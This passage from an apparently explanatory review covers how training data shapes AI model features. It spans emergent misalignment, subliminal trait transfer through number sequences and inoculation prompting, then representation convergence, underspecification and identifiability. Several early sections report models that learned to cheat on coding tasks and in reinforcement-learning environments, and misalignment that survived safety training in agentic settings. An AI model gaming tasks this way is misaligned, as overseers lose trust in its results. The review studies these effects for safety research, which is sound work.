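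After fine-tuning, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI chose the bad option less often than the ordinary model did. This result doesn't fit the idea that models simply take on the behaviour described in their training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that a clear representation of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to suppress.

The added text lowered the average score on seven tests of ability from 49% to between 45% and 47%. Each condition had only one pretraining run, so some of that drop could be chance. The added text also did not protect against emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned the models on narrowly bad data.

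Developers can also filter pretraining text to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that this gives openly released models safeguards that are hard to remove by tampering. Tice and colleagues cite it as evidence that filtering can leave a model ignorant of a chosen technical subject. It is clearer which text to remove for a technical subject than for deceit, since a model can learn to deceive from almost any kind of text about people.

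### What filters miss

A data filter can remove only what its designers know to look for. Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training on harmless answers about unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. A filter for dangerous or malicious text would not have removed any of them.

Subliminal learning is even harder to filter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on those sequences, which contained no references to cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

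The experiment resembles the one in which Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that looked mislabelled. In both, the training data carry a signal that people can't see, and a new network learns it. But the visual signal helped networks classify ordinary photographs correctly, whereas the numbers pass on a preference that somebody gave the teacher.

The effect has appeared in GPT-4o, models of the GPT-4.1 family and two small open models. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small adapter instead of all the weights. If that's right, training all the weights should avoid the effect. The paper tests only open models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Tan and colleagues found early signs that inoculation prompting can also reduce this kind of transfer.

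Examining a model's internal features might catch some of what filters miss. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the standard test found no misaligned answers at that level. The feature was also more active in a model that had been trained to cheat on coding tasks and had passed the same test. In both cases, the researchers already knew about the feature.

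### Evidence from frontier models

Emergent misalignment has the broadest support. Researchers have reproduced it in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and several open models, though developers have since released much stronger systems. The best evidence for the toxic persona feature comes from GPT-4o alone. Tang and colleagues tested persona vectors on models with up to 14 billion weights, and the comparison by Riché and colleagues included models with up to 70 billion. The pretraining experiments used even smaller models, and nobody knows whether 1% of added text would have the same effect in a frontier model.

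Inoculation prompting is the only one of these methods with published results from a frontier developer's own production training. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat in the reinforcement learning environments Anthropic uses for its products. Inoculation reduced the resulting misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. These models learned from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning, the two conditions that left fewer hidden triggers in the smaller experiments. But MacDiarmid and colleagues tested the models without the inoculation prompt, so their figures don't show how much misalignment a similar prompt would bring back.

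The same study found a hidden cue in training without inoculation. Further safety training on chat-style prompts eliminated misaligned behaviour in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked on longer tasks as agents.

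## Does good performance, or scale, fix the features underneath?

If two models can perform equally well while computing different things, a developer can't get the right features just by keeping the model that scores highest. Developers would have little reason to choose data and objectives to produce human-like features if larger and more accurate models learned them anyway.

### The case for convergence

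Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture, objective or type of data. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, so a network that models either well enough should end up representing that world.

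Their measure compares nearest neighbours. For each picture, it finds the k other pictures with the most similar representations in each of two networks. The score is the share of these neighbours that the two networks have in common, averaged over all the pictures. If k is 10 and the networks have four neighbours in common for a picture, the score for that picture is 0.4. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a broad set of visual tasks also had representations more similar to one another.

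The researchers also compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Language models that matched the vision model DINOv2 more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons for this convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and a large network can get closer to the best of them than a small one can. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which should keep large ones from learning very different representations. However, simple solutions don't always use the features people want. Shah and colleagues trained four image classifiers on digits and vehicles, and all four came to rely on the digits, which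 are simpler.

For contrastive learning, Huh and colleagues derive what the networks should converge on. In an idealised world, a network that learns which observations occur close together in time ends up with

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ) + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability of seeing a and b together. If two things each appear 1% of the time and appear together 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 10 and its logarithm about 2.3. Pictures and words that both recorded every event without loss would give the same ratios, so networks trained on either would learn the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, and longer captions did improve the match. Colours offer a small test of the idea. Both the words that occur near colour names and the colours that occur near each other in images give roughly the arrangement that people perceive.

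### Which features vision models share

To find out what vision models have in common, Mahner and colleagues asked people to look at the top images for 1,059 of the dimensions behind their universality scores. People saw no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. Most of the widely shared dimensions group images by meaning, for example as animals or food.

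The shared dimensions are also closer to human judgments. The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions predicted people's odd-one-out choices 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. The shared half was also better at predicting activity in monkeys' visual cortex.

These results support convergence on human-like features, but not the idea that performance or scale causes it. A model's average score had almost no correlation with its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) or its number of weights (0.08). In one group of networks with the same architecture and images, training to recognise objects and scenes led to more shared dimensions than training on tasks such as removing noise, though all the scores in that group were low.

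The convergence is also far from complete. The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54, while repeated analyses of a single model typically agreed at 0.84. The less shared dimensions contributed just as much to a model's overall pattern of similarities as the more shared ones. Mahner and colleagues add that people built most of these models for tasks they find useful, which may explain some of the resemblance.

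Other results suggest that accuracy is a poor guide to how humanlike a model is. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy hardly predicts agreement with people on the odd-one-out task. In Huh and colleagues' own comparison, CLIP matched language models less closely after further training to classify ImageNet photographs.

### What the similarity scores measure

The highest match that Huh and colleagues found between vision and language models was 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether this is strong or weak. With lists of ten neighbours, two models with this score would share an average of 1.6 neighbours. Two unrelated models choosing from 1,000 pictures would share an average of only 0.1, so the match is far better than chance, but most of the neighbours still differ.

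Sharing neighbours is also a weaker requirement than the hypothesis implies. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the score ignores distances, which would also agree if models converged on the same similarities. Suppose one model places a wolf and a fox at distances 1 and 2 from a dog, and another places them at 1 and 50. The score is perfect if the wolf and the fox are the dog's nearest neighbours in both models.

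*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tried a stricter test on 204 pairs of models, which also required the two models to assign nearly equal similarities. Alignment weakened as the required agreement got closer, but 123 pairs still showed significant agreement in their large-scale structure when the similarities had to agree to about 0.0001.

According to Mahner and colleagues, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that greater model width and depth can inflate similarity scores, and that models mainly share local neighbourhoods. The inflation matters because Huh and colleagues attribute convergence partly to scale. The number of pictures compared could also affect the scores. In a small set, a dog's nearest neighbours may be any other dogs, while in a large one they may be dogs of the same breed in the same pose, so agreement requires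 much finer distinctions.

Few of these critics deny that models share something. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that similarity measures are inconsistent with each other and that researchers don't agree on what models are converging towards.

For each word or image class, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) identified the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word or class. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately mapped one model's directions onto another's, including for words left out of the fitting. Models therefore seem to share some of the ways they use their representations, as well as which inputs they treat as similar.

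None of these comparisons tests for features an attacker can exploit, so two models could both score well and still differ in how easy they are to fool.

### Equal on the test set, different elsewhere

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in percentage points.

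| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet (unusual settings and viewpoints) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50s were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on damaged ones.

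D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and objective leave several equally good solutions open. Nothing in the training data favours any one of them, so the random seed can determine which one a network learns. The chest drain is a different problem, because training for accuracy rewards every network for using it.

The larger model was more accurate on every test, but its results varied more than the ResNet-50's on images with altered contrast and on ObjectNet. The comparison probably understates how much large models can differ, because all 30 copies of BiT started from the same pretrained network.

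The problem also appeared in medical models. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning. They performed similarly on images from familiar cameras, but their performance varied more on images from a new type of camera.

These tests measure behaviour, so they can't show whether the networks learned different features or gave the same features different weights. They do suggest that a network can behave better on unusual images without losing accuracy on ordinary ones, since some networks did well on both.

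### One skull, two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every position produces an image. Each neuron's responses across all positions also form an image, which lets researchers see how the network builds the picture.

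One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing their favourites as parents for the next generation. Over many generations, users arrived at a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to copy the skull by gradient descent, and the two pictures look identical.

In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons respond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the copy, the neurons show an irregular patchwork, and the two sides match only in the final layer. Changing one weight in the bred network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, while similar changes to the copy distort the whole picture. The researchers call the copy's organisation "fractured" because it computes the two sides separately, and "entangled" because one weight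 affects unrelated parts.

Features are often directions across many neurons, so looking at single neurons could make an orderly network seem messy. Kumar and colleagues therefore also examined the main directions of variation in each layer and changed the weights in random directions. The copy still looked disorganised.

The experiment covers only the skull and two other pictures, with one network per picture, and relies mostly on judging images by eye. The copy could also fit its training data without representing symmetry, because the data gave the colour of every pixel. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on many skulls to see whether it would learn the rule, but they didn't test this.

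The cause is uncertain too, because the bred network grew from a simpler one and people guided its evolution. Earlier work that used the same evolutionary method with a finished picture as its target produced larger, more bloated networks than Picbreeder's. A fixed target may therefore matter more than gradient descent. The order of learning may also matter, since Picbreeder's users found symmetry long before the skull.

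The evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both versions right. Kumar and colleagues note that GPT-4 may use one method of adding for everything, or may just have learned more separate cases.

Later work disagrees on how general the problem is. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, tend to keep independent factors in separate sets of directions, with each set at right angles to the others. This takes far fewer dimensions than giving every combination of values its own direction. Five independent factors with three values each have 243 combinations, but a network that tracks each factor separately needs only ten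 dimensions.

Training might also encourage better organisation. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds a loss that rewards regular patterns in a network's activations. With this loss, networks that copy Picbreeder images became more orderly, and a transformer needed much less training to learn a type of modular arithmetic. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that well-organised networks also forget less when they learn something new.

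### Why unlabelled data can't identify the true factors

Whether training can recover the real factors behind the data is partly a mathematical question. Suppose every picture in a dataset shows a disc, whose size z₁ and brightness z₂ vary independently. Both follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the two factors by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2

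Each new factor has a variance of ½ + ½ = 1, and the covariance between them is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For Gaussian factors like these, zero covariance means independence, so u₁ and u₂ have the same joint distribution as size and brightness. A program could draw the discs from u₁ and u₂ by rotating them back into size and brightness, and it would produce the same pictures with the same frequencies.

But the new factors mix the old ones. Increasing the size by 1 raises u₁ by 0.71 and lowers u₂ by 0.71. So a network that learns u₁ and u₂ has no separate feature for size, and you couldn't tell from any number of unlabelled pictures that it had learned the wrong factors.

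*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the same problem arises beyond Gaussians, for any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. Infinitely many ways of mixing the factors leave the data unchanged, so recovering the true ones requires assumptions about both the data and the model.

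They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods designed to separate factors, using seven datasets whose true factors they knew. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method. They found no reliable way to tell without labels which models had separated the factors well.

### What extra assumptions can recover

Contrastive learning gets extra information from knowing which images belong together. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) showed that it can recover the true factors behind the images up to a linear transformation, under assumptions about how those factors vary overall and within each pair.

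In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) extend this result to ordinary classification. They assume that each image is generated from a unit-length vector of factors, z, and that different values of z always produce different images. Each class has a centre v, and its members cluster around it in a particular bell-shaped way. The centres must be numerous and well spread out, and training must reach the lowest possible loss.

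A short calculation shows why this works. If all classes are equally common, the true log-odds between classes c and c′ are

κ · ⟨v_c − v_c′, z⟩

where κ measures how tightly each class clusters. The network's log-odds are ⟨w_c − w_c′, f(x)⟩, where f(x) is its representation and the w's are its weights for the classes. At the lowest loss the two are equal for every pair of classes. With enough classes, these equations make f(x) a linear transformation of z. Ten classes provide only nine independent equations, so they can pin down at most nine dimensions.

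The theorem helps explain why a linear probe can often read features that nobody trained the network to output. But a linear transformation can include the rotation in the disc example, so individual neurons may still mix size and brightness. The theorem also applies to unintended features as well as intended ones. If the factors include both a chest drain and a collapsed lung, the network recovers both, and the classifier still uses the drain to the extent that the drain predicts the label.

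Training a model close to the lowest possible loss doesn't fix its features either. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that compute their answers from a final representation in this way. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities and their representations vary in enough directions, a linear transformation maps one representation to the other. But if the probabilities are only almost the same, the representations can be very different.

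For example, two networks could each represent four classes in two dimensions, using the directions right, up, left and down. Network A assigns these directions to classes 1, 2, 3 and 4, in that order, and network B assigns them to classes 1, 3, 2 and 4. Each image's representation has length 1 and points in its class's direction, and each class's weight vector points the same way with length 10. Both networks give the correct class a probability of about 99.99%. But classes 1 and 3 have opposite directions in A and perpendicular directions in B, and no linear transformation can turn opposite directions into perpendicular ones.

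In the networks that Stevinson and colleagues studied, this kind of arrangement determined which small changes would fool them. Two classifiers can therefore have almost the same accuracy and confidence but different weaknesses. Nielsen and colleagues also found very different representations in CIFAR-10 classifiers that performed about equally well, so good performance alone doesn't rule out such differences. Scale may reduce them, since wider networks had more similar representations in tests on artificial data.

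More generally, a network may satisfy an objective placed on a measured feature without changing what it computes.

### Predicting features before training

Most of this evidence comes from examining models after training, when researchers can choose a measure or an explanation that suits the results. A harder test would be predicting a model's features from its data, objective and architecture before training. Hermann and colleagues give an early example, a rule for when a network favours a larger feature over a more accurate one, but it covers only two artificial features in a very simple network.

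Researchers could publish predictions of which cues a realistic model will rely on, how far its accuracy will fall when each cue reverses, and which small changes will fool it. They would then train the model several times with different random seeds. The predictions should include the expected spread between runs, because the seed alone can change how a model behaves on unusual images.

They would compare these predictions with two simpler ones. The first would use only the model's size and expected test accuracy, and the second would assume that the new model will learn whatever features are most common in existing models. If either simpler prediction did as well, choosing the data and objective carefully would add little. If predictions based on the data and objective were clearly better, and remained so for larger models, developers could use them to choose a model's features before paying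 to train it.
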